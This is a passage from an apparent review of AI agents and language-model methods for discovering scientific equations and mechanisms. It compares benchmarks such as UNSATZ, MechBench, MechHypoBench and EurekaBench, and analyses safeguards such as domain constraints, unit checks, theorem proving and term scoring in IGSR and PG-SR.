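| 0.5 | −0.007 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.43 | 0.91 |
| 7.3 | −21 | 20 |

Within the range of those runs, the discarded term was so small that removing it barely changed the fit. One of the hidden tests started both populations near 7.3, where the term would have been the main thing preventing runaway growth. At that test's nutrient supply, the final model's threshold was 1.8, and the predicted population grew without limit.

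DeepSeek could not have run that test, because 7.3 was outside the range it could set. But a run at the lowest supply, starting from a population of 1.25, would probably have been enough. That is the top of the ordinary range in the ecology worlds, and the run would have used less than a tenth of the budget. According to the equation above, a population of 1.25 becomes infinite after about three and a half time units, and a standard run lasts eight.

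The growth of both populations depended on hidden resources, but none of the latent states in DeepSeek's models represented one. The latent states all served to reproduce an uninformative third signal, which was the second population after a short delay.

Agents often revised their models for the worse. In 510 attempts, the agent submitted more than one model, and in 235 of these the last one predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 such cases in which the agent had fitted both models to the same data. In 35 of them, the worse model had the lower training error, so choosing by fit would have selected it. These revisions had little effect on the final scores. Agents replaced a model that solved the world with one that failed in only seven of 720 attempts, because the earlier models had usually failed too. DeepSeek's first ecology model, for example, already had an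 error of 0.29, well above the 0.1 it needed.

A wrong model could also do harm later if an agent starts a new problem from it. Ji and colleagues tested this with pairs of worlds that shared one mechanism. Agents that had solved the first world and carried their model over solved the second in five of six cases, compared with two of six when they started afresh. Agents that carried over a wrong model solved one of 29, compared with two of 29 when they started afresh. These numbers are too small to show any harm from the wrong model. The same agents solved seven of 30 when they were given the true model of the first world instead.

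### Different formulas that pass

A model can be adequate even if its formula differs from the true one. Of the 230 final models that passed the hidden tests, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of latent states. Different combinations of terms can describe nearly the same behaviour, even over a wide range of conditions. A test of symbolic accuracy could have rejected nearly all of these models.

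However, a model can pass the tests with the wrong mechanism. In the ecology world with two hidden resources, GPT-6 Astra first took readings that established how many resources there were. It then fitted one-resource and two-resource models side by side as it collected more data. The model it submitted had an error of 0.091, which was low enough to pass, but it was wrong about which population depletes which resource. It would forecast the populations well, but a manager who used it to decide which population to remove to save a resource could choose the wrong one.

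### Correct laws with wrong explanations

Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, from the group behind SRHarness, built MechBench to measure this difference. According to 机器之心, they took 16 families of known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered them in scientifically meaningful ways, so that an agent could not recite the textbook answer. This produced 512 problems, with a core set of 80 for closer analysis. The agent receives measurements and some scientific background, and has to supply the law that relates the measured quantities and the mechanism that produces it.

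The group checks a submitted mechanism with a probe, a question about an internal quantity that the law alone does not determine. The mechanism has to give the right value for that quantity. Kepler's laws, for example, describe the orbits of the planets, while Newton's mechanics also gives each planet's acceleration towards the sun. In the island example, the group could ask for the birth rate when the law gives only the difference between births and deaths. A probe is unfair if several reasonable mechanisms fit everything the agent knows, so the group searched for rival mechanisms and removed any problem where it found one.

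The table gives the results on the core set. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

| | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law | 35.00% (28 of 80) | 72.50% (58 of 80) |
| Correct mechanism | 13.75% (11 of 80) | 47.50% (38 of 80) |
| Wrong mechanism despite correct law | 64.29% (18 of 28) | 43.10% (25 of 58) |

The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, more than tripled the number of correct mechanisms, so the gap is not fixed. But it still wrongly explained more than two in five of the laws it found. On the hardest problems, with five alterations to the original mechanism, it found half of the laws and an eighth of the mechanisms. Codex had trouble with mechanisms even when the researchers supplied the correct law, which raised its share of correct mechanisms on the core set to only 45 per cent.

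In much of biology and the earth sciences, scientists state a mechanism in words before anyone writes an equation. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on explanations of this kind with MechHypoBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks. For each task, the researchers turned a mechanism from a published paper into numerical functions and applied it to the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. The agent therefore sees measurements with the uneven sampling and groupings of real data, but the researchers know exactly what produced them. Neutral labels replace the scientific terms to make recall harder.

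The agent submits a hypothesis in ordinary language. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads the hypothesis without seeing the data. For pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, it estimates whether the hypothesis implies an increase, a decrease or no change. A fixed program compares these answers with the truth. To see how much the language model's reading affected the scores, Xie and colleagues also submitted the true mechanism, a mismatched hypothesis and no hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for agents without additional scientific instructions.

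| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.8 |

The fair comparison for an agent's score is the score for the true mechanism described in words, since a reader loses some answers whenever it has to interpret prose. Codex fell 23 points short of that score on the easy tasks and 34 on the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on the hard tasks than a mismatched hypothesis. This may be partly because attempts without a valid answer count as no hypothesis, and partly because of how Xie and colleagues chose the hard tasks. In those tasks, the average effect of each factor, taken separately, gives the wrong direction in at least six of ten comparisons.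 An agent that reports the obvious trends in the data will therefore do badly, even though the trends are real.

Scores rose by 10 points when the researchers gave agents a summary of how the measurements varied with the conditions. The summary contained no new data, so the agents had overlooked patterns in the data they already had.

### Predicting as well as scientists, explaining less

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) uses problems from current research, which makes it the closest of the four benchmarks to real science and the hardest to grade. Ten domain experts helped build 26 tasks in neuroscience, astrophysics, geophysics, plasma physics, chemistry and computer science. An agent has four hours to experiment, mostly on scientific simulators, and submits a mechanism as both an explanation and a working program.

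The score has three parts. The first is the program's predictive accuracy on unseen data. The second is a set of constraint tests, which check whether the mechanism contradicts basic assumptions of the field. The third is a set of 306 questions about whether the mechanism explains or establishes a specific point, such as why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the constraints and the questions, and they can run further experiments before they answer. For comparison, Geng and colleagues scored the best existing human solution to each problem in the same way.

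| | Predictive accuracy | Questions answered | Tasks with a violated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two best agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions, but they violated a basic assumption of the field in 10 of the 26 tasks for one agent and 15 for the other. A mechanism that predicts well but violates such an assumption is close to what Saveliev and colleagues warned about. These counts may be somewhat high, because one objection from either judge was enough to fail a submission.

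The comparison with human scientists also favors the humans. Their solutions come from published research, which had no four-hour limit, and the experts based many of the questions on its findings. An agent that discovered something else of value would get no credit for it.

Expert reviewers found that some agents treated a good fit as an explanation. In a task on how an animal searches for food, one agent adjusted the connection strengths between nerve cells until the simulation matched a target response, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism. In a fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that a result might be an artefact of the simulation but did not run the test that would have shown whether it was.

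Agents may do this partly because of how they interpret the task. Geng and colleagues repeated two tasks with Claude Fable 5.1 and told it that a good mechanism should be useful for further research as well as accurate. The questions' contribution to its overall score rose by 10 points in one task and 8 in the other. This hints that instructions matter, but only two tasks were tested, and the agent's instructions had already mentioned that someone would evaluate its insights.

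### Whether the tests are at fault

Flaws in a scientific benchmark can cause low scores. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists at Yale and elsewhere recheck six widely used sets of physics problems. On four of them, the reviewers examined 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these results to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that had rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to real errors in physics. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

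The reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two people checked, and a third person decided those cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which does not affect the agent.

The figure of 12 in 250 is not GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate in physics, because the sample included only questions on which every attempt had failed. Faulty questions are especially likely to be included, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on 21 per cent of attempts on one set and on 5 to 13 per cent on the other five. Some of the remaining mistakes resemble spurious equations. For example, in a problem about an exploding projectile, it applied a valid rule about the centre of mass to fragments that land at different times, where the rule does not hold.

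Ansari and colleagues checked only problems with a definite final answer. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, said that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. His group also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and has not fully solved any. Agents that score high on well-defined problems may therefore score much lower on finding a model.

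The Yale criticism mostly does not apply to UNSATZ. The reference is the program that generated the data, so it cannot contain a mistake in the physics. The scoring compares predictions, so an equivalent formula passes, and it does not use a language model. Ji and colleagues also checked in advance that each world was solvable within its budget. The cut-off of 0.1 is still a choice, however. Claude Fable 5.1's median error on the worlds without randomness was 0.106, so a slightly looser limit would have raised its count.

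MechBench's builders wrote its reference mechanisms themselves, and 机器之心 describes the probes as an automatic check. The article does not explain who or what decides whether a law is correct. LLM-SRBench uses a language model for this. Ambiguity is a larger concern, because the search for rival mechanisms removes only the problems for which it finds a rival. If it misses a reasonable one, an agent that proposes that mechanism will be marked wrong. This would be the same fault as the missing assumptions that the Yale reviewers found in physics questions. Experts could find out how often it happens by reviewing the rejected mechanisms.

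In MechHypoBench, the true answers also come from a known program. Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds checked the tasks, which led the researchers to rebuild 17 mechanisms. A language model interprets the hypotheses, and it could misread them. Judging by the scores for the true mechanism, misreading could lower the score of a hypothesis in words by no more than roughly 12 to 17 points, and the best agent's shortfall was much larger.

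EurekaBench is the most vulnerable to scoring errors, because its problems have no complete known solution and language models judge two of the three parts of the score. But the errors that Geng and colleagues noticed mostly favoured the agents, and their experts found some of the automatic judgements too generous. The fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's submission above the others they had reviewed, but compared it to the work of a master's student in the field.

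## Domain constraints in prompts and in code

The best agents in EurekaBench predicted almost as well as human scientists, but many of their mechanisms broke a basic assumption of the field. One safeguard is to state such assumptions in advance as domain constraints, which are conditions from existing science that an acceptable equation must meet. On the island with room for 1,000 animals, five early counts could not rule out exponential growth. The constraint that a population of a million must shrink rules it out without any new data. But a wrong equation can still meet this constraint, such as a logistic curve with a limit of 760 animals.

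Researchers can write constraints into a prompt and rely on a language model to apply them, or they can write code that tests every equation against the constraints. Prompts take less work, but there is little evidence that they prevent spurious equations. The evidence for code is stronger, although code has also clearly failed in some cases.

### Scientific context in the prompt

Saveliev and colleagues recommend prompting as a safeguard against scientific hallucination. Their program, IGSR, builds an equation as a weighted sum of terms that a language model proposes, and the prompt has a place for a description of the problem. In their example, a simulation of lung cancer treatment, the description lists the tumour volume, the drug concentration, and the drug and radiation doses, with units and typical ranges. It also specifies that the equations should give the rates of change of the volume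 and the concentration.

The description provides context but no constraints. It contains no rule that a tumour's volume cannot be negative, or that the body clears the drug at a rate that doesn't depend on the tumour. A user could add such rules, which is what Saveliev and colleagues have in mind.

Scientific context in a prompt can help by itself. *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models* (Sharlin and Josephson, 2024) used GPT-4 in a loop to propose equations. GPT-4 rediscovered all five known equations it was tested on, and it generally did better when the prompt told it to consider the scientific context. But all five equations were well known, so the context may have reminded GPT-4 of the answer. The study is now mainly of historical interest.

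### A language model as the judge

Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, left the proposals to conventional search programs and used a language model to mark them. They added its mark to the loss, the number that the search tries to make as small as possible:

L = w₁e + w₂s + w₃c

Here e is the mean squared error, s is the size of the formula, c is the language model's penalty, and the three weights add up to 1. The model gives each formula three scores between 0 and 1, for consistent units, simplicity and physical realism, and the penalty is 1 minus their average.

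The prompt includes worked examples. The equation x = v₀t + ½gt², for motion under gravity, gets scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.92, for a penalty of 0.11. The equation E = m + c, which adds a mass to a speed, gets 0.05, 0.70 and 0.15, for a penalty of 0.70.

Taskin and colleagues tested three search programs with three small language models from 2023, using simulated data for a falling ball, a simple oscillation and a damped wave. The penalty brought the final formula closer in structure to the true one in 24 of 27 combinations. On a scale where 1 means identical, PySR's structural similarity for the falling ball rose from 0.81 to 0.99 with the best language model. The three exceptions all came from gplearn on the same problem, where its similarity fell from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.89, although its fit improved.

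They also tried eight versions of the prompt, four of which contained the true formula. A version that described the variables and the experiment did exactly as well without the formula as with it. If the description was enough for the model to recall the formula, the mark measures only how closely a candidate resembles a remembered answer, and would not help with an unknown system.

Some of the published figures are hard to explain. The results for those two prompts are identical to the last digit in all nine combinations of search program and language model, although each is an average over 25 runs of a random search. In some of these cases the program recovered the exact formula but had an R² of only 0.96, when it should have been about 0.9999 at the study's noise level of 1 per cent. Taskin and colleagues attribute the variation to slightly different samples, but these could not produce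 so large a gap.

Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2026) are more cautious in the journal version, which has the same title. They describe the gains as dependent on the search program, the language model and the prompt, and the mark as a heuristic that cannot guarantee physical validity. They also acknowledge that no expert checked the marks, which may therefore reflect a formula's length more than its physics. Simplicity already makes up a third of each mark, and the loss penalises size separately. Replacing the language model's penalty with a heavier penalty on size would show how much the physics contributes. The study also has no out-of-range test, where a physically sensible equation should have its greatest advantage.

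### Letting a second model drop terms

Standard IGSR scores each term by how much the error would grow without it, then keeps the six terms with the highest scores. In a variant called IGSR-Agent, a second language model receives the scores and selects which terms to keep. Saveliev and colleagues present this as the step where scientific knowledge can inform the selection.

The prompt for the second model recommends dropping terms with scores near zero and keeping those with high scores. It also instructs the model to use the problem description and its own judgement, but it contains no instruction to reject a high-scoring term that makes no scientific sense.

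One published reply illustrates the problem. The model was choosing terms for the rate at which the drug's concentration changes, and it called the logarithm of the tumour's volume "critical" because of its high score. In the simulation, this rate depends only on the dose and on how fast the body clears the drug:

dc/dt = u − 0.5c

where c is the concentration and u the dose. The tumour's volume probably scored well because the candidates did not include c by itself. A pharmacologist would have asked why the size of a tumour should control the drug's concentration in the blood. The model had permission to object on those grounds and followed the score.

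The comparison on LLM-SRBench covers 128 problems and seven methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. Errors in the table are normalised, and a rank of 1 is best.

| | IGSR, score only | IGSR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, in-range error | 1.35 | 2.41 |
| Average rank, out-of-range error | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Median in-range error | 0.00000075 | 0.000017 |
| Median out-of-range error | 0.000029 | 0.00115 |
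| True terms recovered | 34.4% | 32.1% |
| Symbolic accuracy | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The second model's equations had a median out-of-range error about 40 times that of the score-only version. This suggests that the second model was not removing spurious terms, which cause the most damage out of range. Materials science was an exception, with an average out-of-range rank of 2.16 for IGSR-Agent and 2.48 for IGSR.

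The two versions did about equally well on six medical and biological datasets. IGSR-Agent had slightly lower errors on three of them, but the differences were within the uncertainty. Saveliev and colleagues suggest that the longer problem descriptions in these datasets may have helped the second model. That is plausible, but they did not test it by shortening the descriptions.

They did test how well the second model chooses terms without the individual scores. When it saw only the equation's overall error, the average test error on the lung cancer problem rose from 0.0013 to 0.29, although the results varied widely between runs. GPT-4o's knowledge of cancer treatment evidently did not make up for the missing scores.

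The paper comes closest to testing prompting directly when it compares the full prompts with shortened ones, which left out the data preview, the worked examples and most of the instructions. With the shortened prompts, the average error on the lung cancer problem rose from 0.0013 to 0.022, again with wide variation. This comparison changed several things at once, and none of them was a scientific constraint. A direct test would run the same prompt with and without a rule, such as "the tumour does not affect the drug's clearance", and count how many of the final equations break it.

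The paper also gives conflicting advice on how to select terms. In the impact statement, it recommends IGSR-Agent as a protection against scientific hallucination. In the main text, it recommends selection by score alone, because a language model might hallucinate a reason to drop a useful term. The published results better support selection by score alone, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both are old models, and a current one might judge terms better.

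### Constraints as code

Xiao and colleagues built PG-SR, a program in which a language model helps write the constraints before the search. Ordinary code then applies them to every equation, so the program does not rely on the model to keep track of them during the search.

For the growth of *E. coli*, the language model suggested some general principles. A researcher compared them with the data, which showed growth peaking at 37 °C and a pH of 7, and the model turned the approved principles into a Python program. Its rules include these:

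- Growth is zero when there are no bacteria.
- There is no growth above 100 °C, below pH 1 or above pH 13.
- Growth has a single peak as temperature changes, and a single peak as pH changes.

A rule of this kind can restrict an equation where there are no measurements, provided the program tests the equation there. However, the temperature limit is very loose. *E. coli* stops growing somewhere below 50 °C, so an equation that still predicts growth at 80 °C could pass.

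When an equation breaks a rule, PG-SR first refits the equation's constants from new starting values, up to ten times. At some stages, it also prompts the language model to repair the equation and specifies which rule was broken.

PG-SR doesn't discard the equations that still fail. Early in the search it scores them almost as if they had passed, and it increases the penalty as the search goes on. The reasoning is that an equation with a fault may be one change away from a good one. Each equation first gets a score for fit:

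s = 0.4 + 1.2S

S is 1 for the best-fitting equation on its island and 0 for the worst. An equation that meets every constraint keeps this score. The score of one that breaks any of them becomes

(1 − φ)s − 1.2φ, with φ = (60ᵗ − 1)/59

where t is the fraction of the search that is complete. The table shows how these formulas treat equations that break a constraint. Equations that meet all the constraints always score between 0.4 and 1.6.

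| Search completed | Worst-fitting violator | Best-fitting violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| 75% | −0.16 | 0.62 |
| 90% | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| 100% | −1.20 | −1.20 |

Halfway through the search, an equation that violates the constraints but has an excellent fit still outranks most of those that meet them. After about 80 per cent of the search, all equations that meet the constraints rank above all those that violate them.

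### Do the checks help?

The most direct evidence comes from adding the same checks and scoring rule to PySR and LLM-SR. Both programs' out-of-range errors fell, though they remained higher than PG-SR's. The programs otherwise searched as before, so the constraints probably caused the improvement.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the quality of the constraints on the *E. coli* problem. The full set gave the best results. A weak set, which specified only the best temperature and pH, gave part of the benefit. A wrong set, which put the best temperature at 15 °C and the best pH at 4, gave results about as good as no constraints.

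They credit this robustness to the scoring rule, which lets the data keep some influence. But their data included the true peak at 37 °C, so the measurements directly contradicted the wrong constraints. A wrong constraint about conditions nobody has measured would be more dangerous, because no data could correct it. The risk is larger with small datasets. When Xiao and colleagues cut the data from 50 to 5 per cent of the original, PG-SR's error hardly changed, and they attribute this to the constraints having come to dominate the search.

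In the experiment with the most puzzling result, PG-SR rejected every constraint-breaking equation from the start. The table compares this with gradual enforcement on the *E. coli* problem.

| Enforcement | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.00132 | 0.00159 |
| Outright rejection | 0.00128 | 0.298 |

When equations that violated the constraints were rejected outright, the final equation fitted slightly better in range, but its out-of-range error was nearly 190 times as large. LLM-SR, which uses no checks, had out-of-range errors of 0.012 and 0.022 on this problem with two different language models. Strictly enforcing correct biological rules therefore gave a worse equation than enforcing none.

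Xiao and colleagues explain that rejection removes useful intermediate equations and so restricts the search. That would account for a search that got stuck on poorly fitting equations, but the fit within the range of the data was no worse. A fuller explanation is that the constraints and the data together still allowed many equations, which agreed within that range and differed outside it, and the program's search method determined which one it returned. If so, a scientist who sees that an equation fits well and passes all the checks cannot tell which of these two results it resembles.

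The comparison may also partly reflect chance. It involves one dataset, and for every method Xiao and colleagues report the best of several runs, without giving the number of runs or explaining how they identified the best one. If a method finds a good equation in only one run out of five, the best of ten runs will be good about 89 per cent of the time, which makes the method look far more reliable than it is. A scientist with an unsolved problem could not choose the best run by its out-of-range error, because calculating that error requires knowing the answers.

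The constraints may also have been unusually informative. Most of the test equations contain invented terms, so established science could not supply every detail. The constraints for one oscillator nevertheless specify that an outside force varies with time, and that the pull towards the centre is stronger on one side than the other. Xiao and colleagues say they based such constraints on patterns in the data, not on the true equations, but researchers who know the true equations may find it easier to notice the right patterns.

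### An equation that passes and is wrong

One of PG-SR's published equations shows how little a set of constraints may rule out. The problem was to find the rate at which a chemical's concentration, A, changes. The true equation is

dA/dt = −0.1899A² + 0.4598A²/(0.7498A⁴ + 1)

The constraints required the rate to be zero at the equilibrium concentration, the concentration to move towards that value from either side, and the rate not to be negative at A = 0. PG-SR returned (0.4579 − 0.1417eᴬ) multiplied by A to a power, where the power is itself a tangle of A raised to powers of A. Xiao and colleagues report that this satisfies the constraints, and they call it "a highly expressive functional form". Putting numbers into both equations gives these rates:

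| Concentration A | True rate | PG-SR's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0209 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.077 |
| 1.0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 1.173 (equilibrium) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.5 | −0.212 | −0.215 |

Near equilibrium the two agree closely, but at a concentration of 0.1, PG-SR's equation gives a rate nearly eight times too high. The out-of-range test evidently did not include such low concentrations, because PG-SR's reported error on it was smaller than PySR's, which was only 0.00000002. A chemist also could not read a mechanism from the formula.

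People can also introduce errors when they change an equation after the checks. For one of the oscillators, PG-SR found a ten-term equation that reproduces the true force near the resting position, −0.2x, almost exactly. Xiao and colleagues then simplified it by removing the terms with small constants. One of those terms, −0.0523 sin(2x), supplied about half of the force near rest. The simplified equation gives −0.095x, which would make the period of small oscillations about 45 per cent longer. It would have been sensible to repeat the checks and tests on the simplified equation.

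### What the guarantee covers

Xiao and colleagues claim "a theoretical guarantee against pseudo-equations". The proof starts from the generalisation bound, whose margin grows with the flexibility of the allowed equations. The equations that meet the constraints, H_C, are part of the full set, H, so they cannot be better at matching random patterns:

𝓡(H_C) ≤ 𝓡(H)

The margin is therefore no larger with constraints than without them. This is correct but much weaker than a guarantee against spurious equations. The two margins may be equal, and Xiao and colleagues do not calculate the difference for any of their problems. The bound also applies only under the original conditions, so the proof doesn't cover the out-of-range improvement in the tests with PySR and LLM-SR.

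In a remark on the proof, Xiao and colleagues treat pseudo-equations as exactly those equations that break a constraint. By that definition, an equation that meets the constraints cannot be a pseudo-equation, whatever it predicts, so the tangled formula for the chemical reaction would count as sound.

They also assume that the true equation meets the constraints. Their own test problems show how easily this can fail. One constraint for the first oscillator is that damping opposes the motion. In the true equation, the part that depends on the velocity v is

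−0.5v³ − 0.5xv = −0.5v(v² + x)

When x is below −v², this force acts in the direction of the motion and speeds it up. The *E. coli* equation has a similar problem. Its squared sine of the pH falls to zero at the limits of growth and rises again beyond them, so growth has more than one peak.

The constraints, if applied strictly, would reject both of these true equations. The code presumably applied looser versions or checked only a limited range, since PG-SR recovered a second oscillator's equation almost exactly even though that equation contains a similar damping term. Looser constraints are less likely to reject a true equation, but they also accept more wrong ones.

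### Checking units

Consistent units are the most widely applicable constraint. The two sides of an equation must have the same unit, quantities that are added must share a unit, and an exponent must be a pure number. A program can check these rules exactly, so a language model doesn't need to score them.

For the pendulum, units almost determine the law. Suppose the period depends only on the length L, in metres, and the acceleration due to gravity g, in metres per second squared. The product LᵖgU, with powers p and U, has the unit

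metres^(p + U) × seconds^(−2U)

The result is in seconds only if U is −½ and p is ½. The period is therefore a pure number times √(L/g), and the data are needed only to determine that number.

The levelling-off curve, T = bL/(c + L), can still pass a unit check if b is a time and c is a length. Fitted constants can absorb any mismatch in units this way. A stricter check would allow constants with units only if they are already known, such as g. It would reject the levelling-off curve, because nothing in the simple pendulum corresponds to b, a time of 3.95 seconds, or to c, a length of 0.95 metres separate from L.

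Such a check would also have rejected PG-SR's complicated formula, which raises a concentration to the power of a concentration. It would not have caught GPT-4's incomplete version of Kuhn's equation. N is a number of electrons and has no unit, so writing N instead of N + 1 leaves the units unchanged. In the Hall–Petch task, the grain sizes had the wrong unit label from the start, so a check that relied on the label would have passed the result.

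Xiao and colleagues report results for several programs, including one, PhyE2E, that combines unit constraints with training on artificial equations. Its out-of-range error was 0.53 on the *E. coli* problem and 0.64 on one of the oscillators, where predicting the average every time would score 1. These figures show that a program can respect units and still predict badly, but they do not measure the effect of the unit constraints, because PhyE2E differs from the other programs in many ways.

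### Deriving an equation from theory

A much stronger requirement is that the equation follow from an accepted theory. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio et al., 2023) describes a system that searches for formulas that fit the data, then uses an automated theorem prover to test whether they follow from a set of axioms. The system doesn't use a language model.

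One of its test cases was Kepler's third law, which relates the time p that two bodies take to orbit each other to the distance d between them. The axioms describe gravity, circular motion and the centre of mass, and together they imply

p = 2π√( d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂)) )

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and G is the gravitational constant. Data from the solar system also fit a simpler formula, in which p is a constant times √(d³). Even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so ignoring the planet's mass changes the period by about 0.05 per cent. For two stars that each have the mass of the Sun, the simpler formula gives a period 41 per cent too long.

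The two formulas fit the measurements of the planets almost equally well, but the theorem prover can prove that only one follows exactly from the axioms. AI-Descartes also estimates how far a candidate is from the derivable formula, including in ranges without data. This estimate separates a useful approximation, such as the simpler formula for planets, from an equation with no basis in the theory.

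Cornelio and colleagues argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (September 2025) that this kind of checking has become more important because AI can produce hypotheses much faster than scientists can verify them. Formal proof is attractive because a computer checks it, and a fluent explanation cannot influence the result.

The method needs a theory that is complete enough to imply the equation and precise enough to write as axioms. Such a theory exists for orbits. It also exists for Kuhn's equation, where counting electron levels yields N + 1, so a formal derivation would have exposed GPT-4's error. No comparable theory implies how the growth of *E. coli* depends on temperature, or how often RNA polymerase II pauses. Equation discovery is most useful in fields like these, where there is the least theory to derive equations from. Even when a proof is possible,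 it shows only that the equation follows from the axioms, which may be wrong.

### When a constraint rejects a discovery

AI-Descartes was also tested on the slowing of moving clocks, a case that shows what wrong axioms would do. In Newton's physics, time passes at the same rate for everyone. A theorem prover that started from this axiom would reject Einstein's correct formula, however well it fitted the measurements.

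Even a unit check can reject a correct new law. In the physics of the 1890s, the brightness of a hot object at a frequency f depended on its temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperature into energy. The only combination with the right unit is a pure number times f²kT/c². This formula works at low frequencies, but it predicts that brightness rises without limit as frequency increases. Max Planck's correct law of 1900 contains a new constant with its own unit, now called Planck's constant. The strict check that rejects the levelling-off curve for the pendulum would have rejected Planck's law for the same reason.

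Rules that summarise past observations are riskier than rules about units or logic. "No growth above 100 °C" is safe for *E. coli*, but one microbe from deep-sea vents grows at 122 °C. A rule that growth has a single peak could fail for a mixture of two strains that prefer different temperatures. Such rules are riskiest when researchers apply them to a new system because they held in all the familiar ones.

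When a constraint conflicts with the data, either one may be at fault. In the 1920s, physicists found that the electrons from a type of radioactive decay carried away less energy than the atomic nuclei had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy in such decays. Wolfgang Pauli kept the constraint and proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle carried the missing energy. Experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. In Planck's case, by contrast, the existing theory had to change.

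If a program discards every equation that breaks a constraint without reporting any of them, scientists would miss both kinds of discovery. PG-SR's final scores have nearly the same effect, because by the end of the search every such equation gets −1.2, however well it fits. A program could instead report the best-fitting equation that broke a constraint and which constraint it broke. A scientist could then look for a mistake in the constraint, an unmeasured quantity or a fault in the data.

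## Testing single terms and comparing repeated runs

Domain constraints depend on knowledge scientists already have, but two other safeguards need only data and computing time. A program can test each term of an equation separately, and a scientist can repeat the whole search to see whether it produces the same equation. Saveliev and colleagues tried both with their program IGSR, using data from simulated cancer patients for which they knew the true equations.

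### The IGSR cycle

IGSR builds an equation as a weighted sum of terms:

f(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + …

Each ψ is a formula, such as the square root of a tumour's volume, and each w is a number. One cycle has four steps:

1. A language model proposes new terms, about ten in the first round and five in later ones. Its prompt describes the problem and lists the terms that earlier rounds kept or dropped.
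2. A program fits the weights of all the current terms to the training data.
3. The program scores each term on separate validation data.
4. It keeps the six terms with the highest scores and fits their weights again.

The score of a term is the rise in validation error when the program removes it and leaves the other weights unchanged:

Δⱼ = MSE(without term j) − MSE(all terms)

For example, on the island with room for 1,000 animals, the true growth per year is N − 0.1N², with N in hundreds of animals. Suppose the model proposes the terms N, N² and √N, and a fit to slightly noisy data gives N − 0.1N² + 0.02√N. The table shows the results of testing this equation on three validation points.

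| N | True growth | All terms | Without N | Without N² | Without √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.44 | −1.56 | 4.04 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −8.04 | 9.06 | 0.90 |
| MSE | | 0.002 | 32.19 | 23.10 | 0 |
| Score | | | 32.19 | 23.09 | −0.002 |

The square root term has a negative score because the equation predicts better without it. A program limited to two terms would keep the right ones.

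IGSR repeats the cycle in a tree search. Each equation is a node, and the search can branch from any node into as many as five new versions. It branches where this sum is largest:

Q + √2 · √(ln P / n)

Q is the node's average reward, where the reward is the negative of the validation error. The number of visits is n for the node and P for its parent, so the second part favours nodes with fewer visits. After 30 expansions, IGSR returns the equation with the lowest validation error.

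The same validation data are therefore used to score the terms and guide the search, which could cause overfitting. Saveliev and colleagues checked this by splitting the data between the two uses. The average test error on the lung-cancer problem rose from 0.0142 to 0.0159, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### What the scores contribute

Saveliev and colleagues also removed parts of IGSR to see how much each one helped. The table gives average normalised errors on the simulated lung-cancer data, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

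| | With term scores | Without term scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.000787 ± 0.000532 | 0.293 ± 0.64 |
| Single chain of cycles | 0.626 ± 1.35 | 4.85 ± 2.36 |

With tree search, removing the scores made the average error about 370 times as large, raising it to 0.293. But the interval around that average extends far below zero, even though errors can't be negative. An interval so wide for its average means that one run produced nearly all of the error, so most runs without scores may have gone well. The interval is even slightly wider than the paper's formula allows for 25 runs, so the average may omit some of them.

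The comparison also changed two things at once, because a language model chose the terms in the versions without scores. In the fairest comparison, which uses that model and the single chain of cycles in both versions, the error was 0.303 ± 0.43 when the model was given the scores and 4.85 ± 2.36 when it was not. These intervals don't overlap, so the scores helped.

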